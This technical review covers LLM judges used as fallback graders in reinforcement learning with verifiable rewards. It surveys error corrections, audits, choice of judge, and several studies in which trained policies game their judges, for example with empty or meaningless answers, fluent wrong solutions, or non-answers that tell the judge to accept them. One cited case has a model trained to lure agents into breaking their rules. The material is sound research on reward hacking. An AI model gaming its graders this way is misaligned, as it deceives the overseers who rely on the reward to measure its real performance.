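| Average | 100% | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The averages are the same as with random errors, but the effects are quite different. The policy learns slightly more slowly on most problems, and it can now learn from 7% of the problems that previously gave it no learning signal. More training with the check alone would not have helped there, since J on those problems was zero. This would fit Huang and colleagues' observation that the gap did not close with more training. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which false negatives that covered a whole domain made the policy stop improving, while random ones mostly delayed its improvement.

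The judge harms training on problems where neither grader accepts a correct answer. On these problems, only wrong answers that the judge accepts earn a reward, so training slowly moves the policy towards them. With the rule-based check alone, these problems would have had no effect.

Real errors fall between the random and the extreme case, and a policy can also apply what it learns on one problem to others. But the example shows why average accuracy poorly predicts what a judge will contribute. It matters more whether the judge recovers correct answers on problems where the check almost always misses them, or only on problems where the check misses them occasionally and already provides a good signal.

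### Estimating the errors from a sample

A developer can also use a judge to measure how often the check is wrong, without letting it change any individual reward. Cai, Wang and Liu (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers*, proposed two ways of correcting training for known error rates. The backward correction replaces each reward r with

(r − ρ⁺) / J

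which averages 1 for correct responses and 0 for wrong ones. It requires both error rates, and if J is small, the division magnifies random fluctuations.

The forward correction needs only the false negative rate, ρ⁻. It gives every accepted response a weight of ρ⁻ and every rejected one a weight of −(1 − ρ⁻). The average weight is then (1 − ρ⁻)ρ⁻ − ρ⁻(1 − ρ⁻) = 0 for correct responses and −J for wrong ones. On average, the update discourages wrong responses and leaves correct ones alone, for any false positive rate that keeps J positive.

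According to Gupta and Joshi, the method estimates the false negative rate during training by sending about 10% of the check's rejections to a small verifier. In the example with 1,000 responses, this means 48 calls instead of 484. An error-free verifier would find about eight correct answers among the 48, which implies about 84 among all the rejections. Since the check accepted 516 correct answers, the estimated false negative rate would be 84/600, or 14%. The imperfect judge from the example would accept about six of the 48, so the estimate would be about 11%. Averaging over many batches reduces the sampling error, but not the error from the judge's mistakes.

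The forward correction raised the policy's score from 20.4 to 31.2 in a test with artificial false negatives that depended on the answer's format. With real graders, Gupta and Joshi report gains of 1.2 to 2.8 points over a rule-based reward. The fallback designs gained about as much with roughly ten times as many calls, although the experiments are too different to compare directly. *Noise-corrected GRPO* describes a related method that also estimates error rates and removes their average effect from the update. It gained up to 6.7 points in mathematics, but it used reward models as graders and estimated their error rates from labelled examples.

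Both methods assume that a response's chance of being misjudged depends only on whether it is correct. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which wrong reference answers matched the policy's typical mistakes, and the forward correction failed even with the true error rates. If the check has the same error rates on every problem, correcting for them does little more than increase the step size, because random errors shrink every average advantage by the same factor. The correction has to come after GRPO divides by the standard deviation, because that division would otherwise cancel it.

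An estimated error rate also can't show which rejected response was correct. If the check rejects all eight responses to a problem, the correction can't distinguish between them. A fallback judge reads each one and may find the correct response. The cheaper method lacks this ability, which is probably the judge's main benefit on problems the check can't grade.

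## Which of the judge's errors does the trained model learn?

If the judge accepts a certain kind of wrong answer and the policy sometimes writes such answers, training can make them more common until they replace real solutions. Random errors mostly slow learning, and errors about single questions mostly affect only those questions. A judge's average error rate is therefore a poor guide to how much it will harm training. The fallback design doesn't stop the policy from learning wrong answers that the judge accepts, because the rule-based check passes every answer it rejects to the judge.

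### Random, learnable and question-specific errors

The theory based on J describes random errors. The policy can't exploit these errors by changing how it writes, and at realistic rates they reduce performance only slightly. In an experiment in *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter policy averaged 48.4% on six benchmarks after training with a clean reward, 47.8% when the grader randomly rejected 10% of correct responses, and 46.8% when it randomly accepted 10% of wrong ones.

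A learnable error depends on something the policy controls, such as layout, wording or length, so its rate changes during training. Suppose a judge accepts a quarter of meaningless answers, and one in every 10,000 of the policy's responses is meaningless at the start. This flaw then affects 0.0025% of responses, far too few to show up in an ordinary accuracy test. If the policy comes to write only meaningless answers, the judge wrongly accepts a quarter of the policy's responses.

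A question-specific error comes from the question or its reference answer, so the policy has no general trick to learn. Wrong reference answers are an example. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that replaced correct references with the model's own typical mistakes. Replacing 10% lowered the average score across five mathematics benchmarks by 1.5 points, and replacing all of them lowered it by 9.8. In another case they cite, programming tests that missed some bugs raised the training reward by about eight points but barely changed accuracy on held-out problems.

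The same mistake can be question-specific or learnable, depending on whether the policy can avoid it. According to *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026), a check is most likely to fail repeatedly on the same problem when the answer has a complicated form. The policy can learn to avoid the error if it can write the answer in a simpler form, but not if the reference has an unusual form that the policy can't guess.

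### Why the fallback design is exposed

In a fallback design, a wrong answer that the judge accepts gets the same reward as a correct one, because the check can't overrule the judge. Meaningless answers don't match any reference, so they all reach the judge as long as the program can extract something from them. Their reward is then exactly what it would be with the judge alone. A gate would give them a reward of 0, and HERO's bands would keep their reward close to 0.

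Such answers earn more than genuine attempts only on problems the policy rarely solves. In the earlier example, the check and judge together accept 93% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. On a problem that the policy solves 10% of the time, a genuine attempt earns 0.1 × 0.93 + 0.9 × 0.05, or about 0.14 on average, while a meaningless answer that the judge accepts a quarter of the time earns 0.25. The genuine attempt's average rises to 0.49 if the policy solves the problem half the time. The two kinds of answer earn the same when the policy's success rate is about 23%.

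J does not reveal this problem. Even if every wrong answer were meaningless, J would be 0.93 − 0.25 = 0.68, which is safe according to the theory of random errors. That theory compares correct responses with wrong ones, but the policy can learn to write meaningless answers much more easily than correct ones.

### A verifier that improved on tests and failed in training

Huang and colleagues saw this happen with a judge they had tried to improve. They fine-tuned their small frozen judge, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on about 20,000 of its own gradings that agreed with GPT-4o's. The resulting model, R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, is the verifier with the poor training results in the earlier table. On answers that Math-Verify had rejected, average precision rose from 0.68 to 0.73 and recall from 0.49 to 0.62, although only the fine-tuned version was given the question.

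They then used it as the fallback judge in training and compared the training reward with an oracle reward, a more trusted grade from GPT-4o.

| Training problems | Fallback judge | When the training reward left the oracle reward |
|---|---|---|
| DeepscaleR | Base model | No divergence |
| DeepscaleR | Fine-tuned verifier | About step 450 |
| Skywork-OR1 | Fine-tuned verifier | About step 400 |
| General science | Fine-tuned verifier | About step 200 |

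On DeepscaleR, the training reward and the oracle reward stayed close for 450 steps. Then the training reward surged, the oracle reward eventually fell steeply, and benchmark accuracy collapsed. The policy had started to submit nearly empty answers or long stretches of meaningless text, and the verifier accepted them. In general science, the gap between the rewards reached about 0.2. Even the best checkpoint of that run scored slightly below the 36.4% that the model had scored on GPQA-Diamond before any training.

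The base model showed no such problem in its one training run, which used DeepscaleR. Huang and colleagues did not test it on Skywork-OR1 or in science, where the fine-tuned verifier failed sooner.

Gupta and Joshi cite similar failures. In one run with an LLM judge, 94% of the policy's outputs became the same meaningless phrase, and in another experiment five of ten runs collapsed, mostly to empty answers. *PROBE* (2026) describes a case outside mathematics, in which a model learned to draw tool-using agents into breaking their operating rules and an LLM judge decided whether they had done so. For one rule, the breaches that the judge flagged rose from 133 to 302 during GRPO training, but a deterministic check confirmed none of them. A gate would have withheld the reward for all of these flagged breaches, which a fallback reward would have counted as successes.

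### Was the policy too weak to find the flaw?

In a static test, the base model accepted empty answers almost as often as the fine-tuned version did, so it was not inherently safe. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policies were not strong enough to exploit this weakness. If so, a judge that works well with one policy may fail with a stronger one, and a developer who moves to a larger policy can't rely on the earlier run as evidence that the judge is safe.

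This explanation seems incomplete. The same 7-billion-parameter policy did find the fine-tuned verifier's flaw, and writing an empty answer takes no mathematical skill. A stronger policy also solves more problems, so it has less to gain from meaningless answers. But it may be able to write convincing wrong answers that a weak policy can't.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) tested whether the ability gap between policy and judge determines how soon exploitation starts. It trained policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics, in 12 pairings with frozen judges. The judge's quality mattered most for how far exploitation went. Late in training, a 7-billion-parameter judge accepted about half of the wrong answers, while the other judges accepted between 76% and 99%. In one planned comparison, the policy fooled the judge 3.5 times sooner when the judge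 had the larger advantage, the opposite of what one would expect from the ability gap.

These results carry over only in part. Wang's judges had no reference answer, and they were fooled by fluent solutions that contained a mistake. In one, every step was right except the last sum, which gave 31 instead of 41. A judge with the reference answer would easily catch that error. All but one of the judges were at least as large as the policy, so the experiment can't rule out that a much stronger policy would find flaws in the judge that these policies missed.

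### How common the behaviour is, and whether it helps

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) deliberately added flaws to a grader, one at a time, to study which ones a policy exploits. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps on arithmetic with long decimals, a task for which an exact grader exists. With the exact grader, the models' success rate rose from about 20% to about 90%.

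False negatives that followed a learnable pattern did little lasting damage. When the grader rejected correct answers in a common layout, the policy learned to avoid that layout and then improved as usual. Even a grader that rejected every answer written in English only delayed learning.

False positives were much worse. A grader that accepted roughly right answers was accepting almost every wrong answer by step 50. Nearly all rewards were then equal, so learning stalled. Gupta and Joshi report that when the grader accepted any response containing a particular word, accuracy levelled off at 64.3% with one word and fell to 0.6% with another, compared with 85.6% for the exact grader.

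The policy adopted the style of writing in which the word usually occurs, rather than just inserting the word into an otherwise unchanged solution. The less harmful word belonged to a style in which the policy still wrote mostly correct solutions. The other word led the policy to write code it couldn't run and then invent a result.

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with a quantity they call conditional advantage:

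C(t) = the average of A*(y) over all responses y that have property t

Here A* is the advantage the response would have received from an error-free grader. Suppose four of eight responses are correct, so A* is +1 for correct responses and −1 for wrong ones. If one correct response and two wrong ones contain the word, C = (1 − 1 − 1)/3, or about −0.33. C measures whether the behaviour that the flaw rewards tends to go with correct answers, not how much reward the flaw adds.

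Egashira and colleagues then repeated the experiment with many short word sequences as triggers. The outcome depended on the conditional advantage and on how often the policy used each sequence before training.

| Before training | Behaviour goes with correct answers | Behaviour goes with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Common | Accuracy levels off too low | Accuracy collapses |
| Rare | The behaviour spreads and accuracy levels off too low | The behaviour fades with little effect |

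The grader's initial error rate was a poor predictor of the trained model's quality. One test halved the range of approximate answers that the grader accepted, so that it accepted only overestimates or only underestimates. The grader then made fewer mistakes at the start of training but produced worse models, probably because it steadily pushed their answers in one direction.

Meaningless answers took over in Huang and colleagues' runs, although the table suggests that they should fade because they are always wrong and normally rare. One possible reason is that Huang and colleagues sampled 8,192 responses per step, while Egashira and colleagues sampled 256. An output that occurs once in 10,000 responses would appear in most steps with 8,192 samples, but only about once every 40 steps with 256.

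### Predicting which flaw the policy will exploit

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turned this into a prediction that developers can make before training. The idea is that GRPO can only reinforce a bad answer if the policy writes it and the judge accepts it. They define the exposure of a flaw as

exposure = N × p × f

where N is the number of responses per training step, p is the share of the starting policy's responses that are of this kind, and f is the share of these that the judge accepts. Exposure is the number of such answers that the judge is likely to accept in each step. With 256 responses, a kind of answer that makes up 4% of them and that the judge accepts 60% of the time has an exposure of about 6.

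They tested this with 14 known kinds of empty or meaningless answer. The untrained policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, produced only 19 of these among 174,760 responses, too few to study directly, so they mixed some into a short fine-tuning stage, in different proportions, before reinforcement learning. Each of the 36 main runs used one of seven judges as its only grader, and most runs had some of these answers mixed in. All the judges saw the reference answer.

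The policy learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the first flaw it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That flaw was the one the judge accepted most often in only six of these runs, and the one the policy produced most often in only two. The judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not help predict exploitation. In six further runs, Lyu and colleagues mixed in just two kinds of bad answer, chosen so that exposure and one of the simpler predictors gave different predictions. The prediction based on exposure was correct in all six.

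They also retested the two judges that Huang and colleagues had compared. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned verifier in all three runs, although that verifier was more accurate than the base model on ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%). The policy exploited the base model in one run of three, the only one in which exposure was high enough. So circumstances partly explain why the frozen base model wasn't exploited in the original experiment. The policy could exploit that model without being any stronger, if it started out writing the right kind of bad answer often enough.

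The policy exploited the judge only on hard problems, which it had originally solved once or twice in eight attempts, and never on those it had solved five to seven times. An accepted answer's advantage was about 2.6 times as large on the hard problems as on the easier ones, because the judge accepted fewer of the other responses in the group. This is a drawback for the fallback design, since recovering a missed correct answer is also most valuable on hard problems.

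When Lyu and colleagues added a rule to reject the kind of answer that had exploited one of the judge's flaws in an earlier run, the policy exploited a different flaw only 10 or 20 steps later. A developer who finds one flaw should therefore expect others.

The judge was the only grader in these runs, but adding a rule-based check would have changed little, because it would have rejected all the meaningless answers and passed them to the judge. A bigger limitation is that the researchers planted the flaws. In three control runs without planted answers, the policy exploited no flaws in 300 steps. The method also covers only the kinds of answer that the developer thought to test, and a larger policy may invent new ones.

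### Graders that overrate and graders that make noise

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of flawed grader on a task where the true reward could be computed exactly. A model with 4 billion parameters had to name the features of a request that led a set of access rules to allow or block it. A program identified the correct features and scored the model's answer from 0 to 1 for naming all of them and no others. The model scored 0.73 before training. The researchers then trained it for 150 steps with each flawed version of this program.

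| Grader used in training | True score after training (one figure per run) |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.84, 0.91 |
| Ignores irrelevant reasons, tests whether the rest are sufficient | 0.67, 0.64 |
| Ignores irrelevant reasons, counts the real ones | 0.69 |
| Random errors in reading 5% of features | 0.82 |
| Random errors in reading 15% of features | 0.68, 0.65 |
| Based on an outdated set of rules | 0.88, 0.84 |
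| LLM judge | 0.87 |

The two graders that did not penalize irrelevant reasons scored long lists too high, and the policy learned to cite almost every feature. In one run it cited eight features where three were enough. The grader gave that model 0.94, although the model's true score had fallen to 0.67. The grader with outdated rules gave wrong scores but mostly ranked explanations in the right order. Its errors did no clear harm, since GRPO depends mainly on that order.

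Random errors did considerable harm in this test, but the 15% error rate applied to each of ten features, so about 80% of explanations contained at least one misreading. That is much more noise than a 15% chance of a wrong verdict.

Arunkumar and colleagues found that, for the same amount of misranking, graders that overrated did 2.3 times as much damage as graders that underrated. When they repeated the experiment with other software and models, overrating was again worse, but the damage was much smaller. For the first of the two overrating graders, it was between 0.02 and 0.10, compared with about 0.22 originally. The direction of the effect is therefore better established than its size.

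The result for the LLM judge is encouraging, but it comes from a single run. The judge's task was also narrow, much like that of a judge given a reference answer. It only identified the features that an explanation named, and exact code did the rest.

Arunkumar and colleagues recommend preferring graders that underrate. In a fallback design, the average error can mislead. In the example with 1,000 responses, the hybrid reward misses 42 correct answers and accepts 20 wrong ones, so it underrates the policy overall. But the judge only raises rewards, and the policy can learn to exploit any reward the judge raises by mistake.

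### What carries over to new questions

The errors discussed so far concern how the policy writes. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, asked what a policy learns from a judge's mistakes about the questions themselves. In 814 runs, they trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer trivia questions or say "I don't know". The model earned a reward of 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected answer, and 0.5 for "I don't know". The main judges saw no reference answer.

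The policy learned a grader's mistakes about single answers only for the training questions. One artificial grader accepted an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers. After training, this grader accepted 83% to 85% of the policy's wrong answers to the training questions, because the policy had memorised the ones that were rewarded. On new questions, the grader accepted 35% to 36%, about the rate expected by chance.

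When a judge is wrong about a whole kind of question, the trained model extends the error to new questions of that kind. The 750 training questions included 12 about the capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire, that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly. A strict judge rejected 11 of the 12 answers. On questions that weren't in the training set, the trained model refused to name 98% of the former states' capitals that it could name before training. It still had the knowledge, since it answered 94% of the refused questions correctly when Yue and Vance prevented it from saying "I don't know".

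To test whether those 12 verdicts were the cause, the researchers changed only them, by hand. With a more lenient grader, the model refused 5% of the questions about former capitals when the grader accepted all 12 answers, and 90% when it rejected all 12. Neither overall accuracy nor the overall refusal rate showed that the model had stopped answering most questions in that category.

This particular failure is unlikely in a fallback design that gives the judge a reference answer. Without a reference, the judge has to rely on its own confidence, and the blind spots appeared when the researchers made it strict enough to teach the model to abstain. When the same judge had the reference, the model lost none of the capitals. This comparison alone doesn't prove that the reference prevents blind spots, because the judge without it also caused none at the same ordinary threshold. But at that threshold,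 the judge without the reference accepted so many wrong answers that the model never learned to abstain. With the reference, the judge can separate right answers from wrong ones without the extra strictness.

Most mathematics training also gives no reward for "I don't know", so if both graders reject every correct answer of some kind, the group provides no signal and the policy has no incentive to refuse. If a developer adds a reward for abstaining, however, the policy may learn to refuse. In one of Yue and Vance's datasets, a simple string comparison with the reference rejected more than a third of correct answers. Llama trained on this dataset refused 70% of new questions, and four of six runs with a Qwen model ended with the model refusing everything. A fallback judge should help prevent this.

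Their findings also help explain why meaningless answers are so damaging. When a grader rewarded a feature of an answer's form, the policy carried that feature over to new questions. In all eight runs, a grader that favoured long answers made the policy write longer answers to new questions. An empty or meaningless answer doesn't depend on the question, so a policy that learns to write one can use it for any question.

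### Correcting the reward with audits

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that training logs alone can't show whether a grader has accepted wrong answers. The same grader could be used in two worlds, one where every answer it accepts is correct and one where some are wrong. If it gives the same verdicts in both, training proceeds identically and produces the same logs. To tell the worlds apart, someone has to check some answers independently, which Moya and colleagues call an audit. Even a quick look at an obviously empty answer counts as one.

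The simplest way to use a trusted grader is to have it replace the judge in some training steps. Egashira and colleagues found that when they used their exact grader in one step out of ten, most runs that would otherwise have plateaued were only delayed. To prevent a collapse, they needed it in every second step. Even then, the policy usually kept the rewarded behaviour and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

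Moya and colleagues instead use audits to change the direction of each update. Let g be the direction that most increases the share of accepted responses, and h the direction that most increases the share of audited responses that the grader wrongly accepted. Ordinary training moves along g. Their correction moves along

g − λ(h − (h·g / g·g) g)

where λ sets its strength. Subtracting h makes the audited errors less likely. The last term removes the part of h that points along g, so that the correction leaves the growth in acceptances unchanged. If the grader accepts every correct response, accepted responses consist only of correct ones and errors. When the correction makes the errors rarer without changing the total, correct responses must become more common.

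The researchers tested this on a small task in which a 0.5-billion-parameter model had to replace a series of digits, but the grader checked only the last two. Each prompt contained a hint in which only the last two digits were correct. After ordinary GRPO, the grader accepted 99.4% of responses, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when the researchers audited every accepted response, and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them.

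A fallback design would reduce the work of auditing, because the check's acceptances are nearly always right in ordinary mathematics. In the example with 1,000 responses, an auditor would only need to review the 62 of 578 acceptances that came from the judge, or about 16 to sample a quarter of them. This number would rise if the policy began to exploit the judge, since more acceptances would come from the judge.

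However, the guarantee assumes that the grader never rejects a correct answer and that the audits cover every kind of error the policy makes. A fallback design still rejects some correct answers, and the correction can then reduce accepted errors while the total number of correct answers falls. The experiment also used a single, obvious flaw that was deliberately planted, so it doesn't show how well the correction would work against a real judge with several flaws.

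## Which model should be the judge, and should it stay frozen?

The best frozen judge is probably a recent general-purpose model that reasons before giving its verdict. Much of the published evidence comes from small models released in 2024 or early 2025, and newer models grade better. The main alternative is a small discriminative verifier, which almost never accepts meaningless answers but may do worse on unfamiliar kinds of question. Freezing the judge keeps the run simple and the grading standard constant, but the model being trained can exploit any flaw in the judge until the run ends.

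### Accuracy on the answers a check rejects

Huang and colleagues tested six general-purpose models and four fine-tuned verifiers on answers that Math-Verify had rejected. The table gives average precision and recall over their four mathematics datasets for most of these judges. The last column shows how often a judge accepted a meaningless answer in a separate test, which also covered larger models.

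| Judge | Kind | Precision | Recall | Meaningless answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | General | 0.66 | 0.54 | 6.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | General | 0.84 | 0.51 | 3.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | General | not tested | not tested | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | General, long reasoning | 0.68 | 0.49 | 12.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | General, long reasoning | 0.79 | 0.59 | 8.6% |
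| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | General, long reasoning | not tested | not tested | 1.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics-specialised | 0.80 | 0.55 | 22.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | Mathematics-specialised | not tested | not tested | 12.0% |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | Fine-tuned, generative | 0.73 | 0.62 | 18.8% |
| general-verifier | Fine-tuned, generative | 0.90 | 0.86 | 7.7% |
| xVerify-0.5B | Fine-tuned, discriminative | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.1% |
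| xVerify-3B | Fine-tuned, discriminative | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.4% |

The best general-purpose model recovered 59% of the correct answers that the check had missed, and the best fine-tuned verifier recovered 86%. Among the models with 7 billion parameters, long reasoning and specialising in mathematics each raised recall slightly but lowered precision, so neither gave a clear advantage. The fine-tuned verifiers had the advantage of seeing the question, and the comparison includes no general-purpose model with more than 7 billion parameters.

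*PRIME* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer test with a different ranking. Experts labeled 2,530 solutions to college-level problems in mathematics, science and engineering, and this time the general-purpose judges received the question. The table shows how often each grader was right about the final answer.

| Grader | Kind | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | Rules | 67.7% |
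| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | General | 79.7% |
| Qwen3-4B-thinking-2507 | General, long reasoning | 90.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | General, long reasoning | 90.0% |
| general-verifier | Fine-tuned, generative | 77.1% |
| xVerify-9B | Fine-tuned, discriminative | 84.9% |
| CompassVerifier-32B | Fine-tuned | 88.7% |

The verifier that had led the earlier test did worse here than every general-purpose model. Of two models of the same size, the one that used long reasoning scored ten points higher. The test is hard, particularly for gpt-oss-120b, because Wang and colleagues kept only solutions on which that model contradicted itself in eight attempts. The gap between 0.59 and 0.86 therefore seems to reflect a weakness of small, older models that had to grade without seeing the question, and a current general-purpose judge won't necessarily share it.

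Wang and colleagues also trained two base models on WebInstruct-Verified, using several of these graders as the reward. In most runs, the reward required both sound reasoning and a correct final answer. The scores below are percentages averaged over seven benchmarks.

| Grader in training | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-14B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 17.1 | 24.8 |
| Math-Verify | 35.0 | 39.1 |
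| CompassVerifier-32B | 34.2 | 40.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.4 | 42.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.2 | 42.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 41.3 | 44.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 41.7 | 47.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b, final answer only | 37.1 | 43.2 |

When gpt-oss-120b judged only the final answer, the policies scored 2.1 and 4.1 points higher than with Math-Verify, about as much as the fallback designs gained. Having it judge the reasoning too added another 4.6 and 3.9 points. A fallback judge can't provide this further gain, because it is only run on responses that the rule-based check rejects. A judge that withholds the reward from accepted answers with faulty reasoning could provide it, but would also reject some answers with sound reasoning.

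Increasing the judge from 20 to 120 billion parameters helped much less than increasing it from 8 to 20 billion did for the smaller policy. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) compared the same two gpt-oss models as judges on instruction-following tasks, using the same checklists for both. The trained policies scored 85.9% with the smaller judge and 86.6% with the larger one. An exact rule-based check gave a slightly higher score of 87.2%.

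Judges of similar size can differ greatly in how many wrong answers they accept. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang trained the same small policy against three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, none of which had a reference answer. Late in training, the Qwen2.5 judge accepted 47% of wrong answers, the Llama-3.1 judge 76% and the OLMo-2 judge 89%. A developer therefore has to test the particular model, because its parameter count is a poor guide to how it will grade.

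### How accurate does a judge have to be?

Gupta and Joshi cite a study by Yan and colleagues in which judges with 81% accuracy or less left the policy worse than before training, while judges with 92% or more improved it. This suggests a rough target, but the threshold doesn't carry over to other tests. The judges that Wang and colleagues used in training were right about only 73% to 82% of the solutions in their benchmark when they had to assess both answer and reasoning, yet every judge raised the policy's score by at least 15 points. Wang's benchmark contains only solutions that are hard to grade, so the same judges would be more accurate on ordinary responses.

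Accuracy is also a misleading measure for a fallback judge. Precision and recall on the answers the check rejected are more informative. In the test by Huang and colleagues, only about one in six of the answers that reached the judges was correct, so a judge that rejected everything would be 83% accurate and add nothing to the check. Their small frozen judge was about 87% accurate, below the 92% mark, but the policy trained with it still did better than the one trained with the check alone.

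Random errors can't easily explain why a judge with 81% accuracy would do harm. If the judge makes both kinds of error equally often, J is 1 − 0.19 − 0.19 = 0.62, and the policy should learn more slowly but not get worse. Harmful judges at this level probably made errors that the policy could exploit. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a case in medicine, where judges applied lists of criteria. The weaker judge agreed with a panel of stronger models 76% to 82% of the time. The policy trained with it peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With a judge that agreed 92% of the time, the policy was still improving when training ended.

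Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, looked for such a relationship across medical, legal and financial tasks and found a loose one. They screened 52 models and trained policies with 12 of them. Two of the judges, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3-8B, agreed with stronger models almost equally well on hard medical tasks, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of about 0.76. Training with Gemma 4 26B produced one of the best policies, but training with Qwen3-8B left the policy worse than before. This may be partly because that policy had started as a copy of Qwen3-8B, but Plesner and colleagues did not establish the cause. Very low agreement was a warning sign, as training with a judge whose F1 was 0.54 left the smallest policy far below its starting score, although the largest policy still improved slightly.

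Wang and colleagues report a much stronger relationship, in which a judge's accuracy on their benchmark explains more than 92% of the variation in the policies' final scores. That figure rests on only five judges per policy, and benchmark accuracy doesn't predict what happens when a policy finds a flaw in the judge. The fine-tuned verifier that collapsed in training, for example, had been more accurate than its base model. A static test is therefore useful for ruling out weak judges but not reliable for choosing between good ones.

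If a developer has to choose between precision and recall in a judge, precision is probably worth more. *JURY-RL* (2026) used a high-precision formal proof checker as its grader and varied how many candidate answers it checked. Recall differed widely across runs, but final accuracy was about the same. A proof checker is a much stricter grader than an LLM, so this is only indirect evidence about LLM judges.

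### Which judges accept meaningless answers?

Huang and colleagues took 471 problems from DeepscaleR and paired each with 13 kinds of answer that contained no solution, such as stray symbols, random characters and instructions to accept the answer. They counted how often each judge marked these answers correct. The last column of the first table gives the averages.

Larger models mostly did better. The share of non-answers they accepted fell from 6.2% for Qwen2.5-1.5B to 1.2% for Qwen2.5-72B. Qwen2.5-Math-72B, which is specialised for mathematics, accepted ten times as many as the general model of the same size. Training on mathematics may have weakened its ability to follow the grading instructions, but no experiment tested this.

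These averages can make a judge look safer than it is, because a policy needs only one flaw to exploit. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 10% of one kind of non-answer, and Qwen2.5-32B accepted nearly 17% of another. Acceptance rates can vary even more between individual answers of the same kind. Lyu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B accepted one particular non-answer on 69% of problems and another on 86%, although its average in the earlier test was only 3.7%. When they put these two answers in a combined 3% of the policy's fine-tuning examples, the policy exploited the judge in both runs.

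Results also vary with the test. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Qwen2.5-72B accepted 66.8% of non-answers, compared with 1.2% in the test by Huang and colleagues. The two experiments used different non-answers and grading tasks. A published robustness score therefore cannot replace testing the judge with the prompt and problems the run will use.

Newer models seem to have fewer flaws. Lyu and colleagues audited seven judges, including Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a general-purpose model from 2026. It accepted essentially one of the 14 non-answers they tried, a clear improvement on the older Qwen models. The discriminative verifier xVerify-0.5B accepted each of the 14 on at most 0.4% of problems, and the policy never exploited it in six runs.

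### Why are discriminative verifiers harder to fool?

To test whether this resistance persists during training, Huang and colleagues used xVerify-3B as the fallback judge on DeepscaleR. At the seven checkpoints they report, the average training reward was never more than 0.004 above the oracle reward from GPT-4o, and the gap did not grow. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 6.9% at step 50 to 21.7% at step 550.

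The best checkpoint trained with the frozen general-purpose judge reached 20.4% on the same test. The difference is less than half a problem out of 30, and AIME is the only benchmark reported for the xVerify run. The run shows that a fine-tuned verifier can stay reliable for 550 steps, but it doesn't show that a discriminative verifier trains a better policy or that a frozen general-purpose judge would have failed. The frozen judge's reward also stayed close to the oracle's.

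Huang and colleagues give two reasons for the resistance:

1. A generative judge writes text before its verdict, and a misleading answer can steer that text. If the judge starts by restating a claim that the answer is correct, its later reasoning may build on the claim. A discriminative judge has no intermediate text to steer.
2. A discriminative verifier learns only to separate correct answers from incorrect ones, which encourages it to ignore irrelevant features of the answer. A generative verifier learns to produce whole passages of reasoning and may pick up misleading associations between style and correctness.

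Their experiments can't separate these reasons. Both discriminative verifiers they tested come from the xVerify family, so they share a training method that wasn't used for the other verifiers. A fair test would fine-tune the same model on the same verdicts, once with reasoning and once without.

The results for general-purpose models only partly support the first reason. If text before the verdict were the main weakness, models that reason at length should be easier to fool. That was true at 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, where the DeepSeek models accepted about twice as many non-answers as the Qwen2.5 models. At 14 and 32 billion, the DeepSeek models accepted slightly fewer. Long reasoning may lead small models into more errors but help larger ones notice that there is no answer.

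### Reasoning judges on tasks without answer keys

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, came close to this fair test, but on open-ended requests with no reference answer. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models to reproduce the quality scores, from 0 to 9, that gpt-oss-120b gave to responses. Some judges learned to output only the score. The others also learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, then trained further with reinforcement learning. In a static test, the two kinds of judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b about equally well.

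Policies trained with non-reasoning judges earned more and more reward from their own judge, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell. Giving these judges written grading criteria did not solve the problem. A reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters produced a policy that gpt-oss-120b rated highly, but a non-reasoning judge with 14 billion parameters did not. Longer reasoning made the reasoning judges more effective.

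Both reasons Huang and colleagues give for xVerify's resistance also apply to these non-reasoning judges, yet the policies exploited those judges. Leaving out the reasoning is therefore not enough to protect a judge. It probably works for xVerify because comparing an answer with a reference is a narrow task. A judge that assesses quality without a reference has much more to work out, and without reasoning it may have to rely on superficial features.

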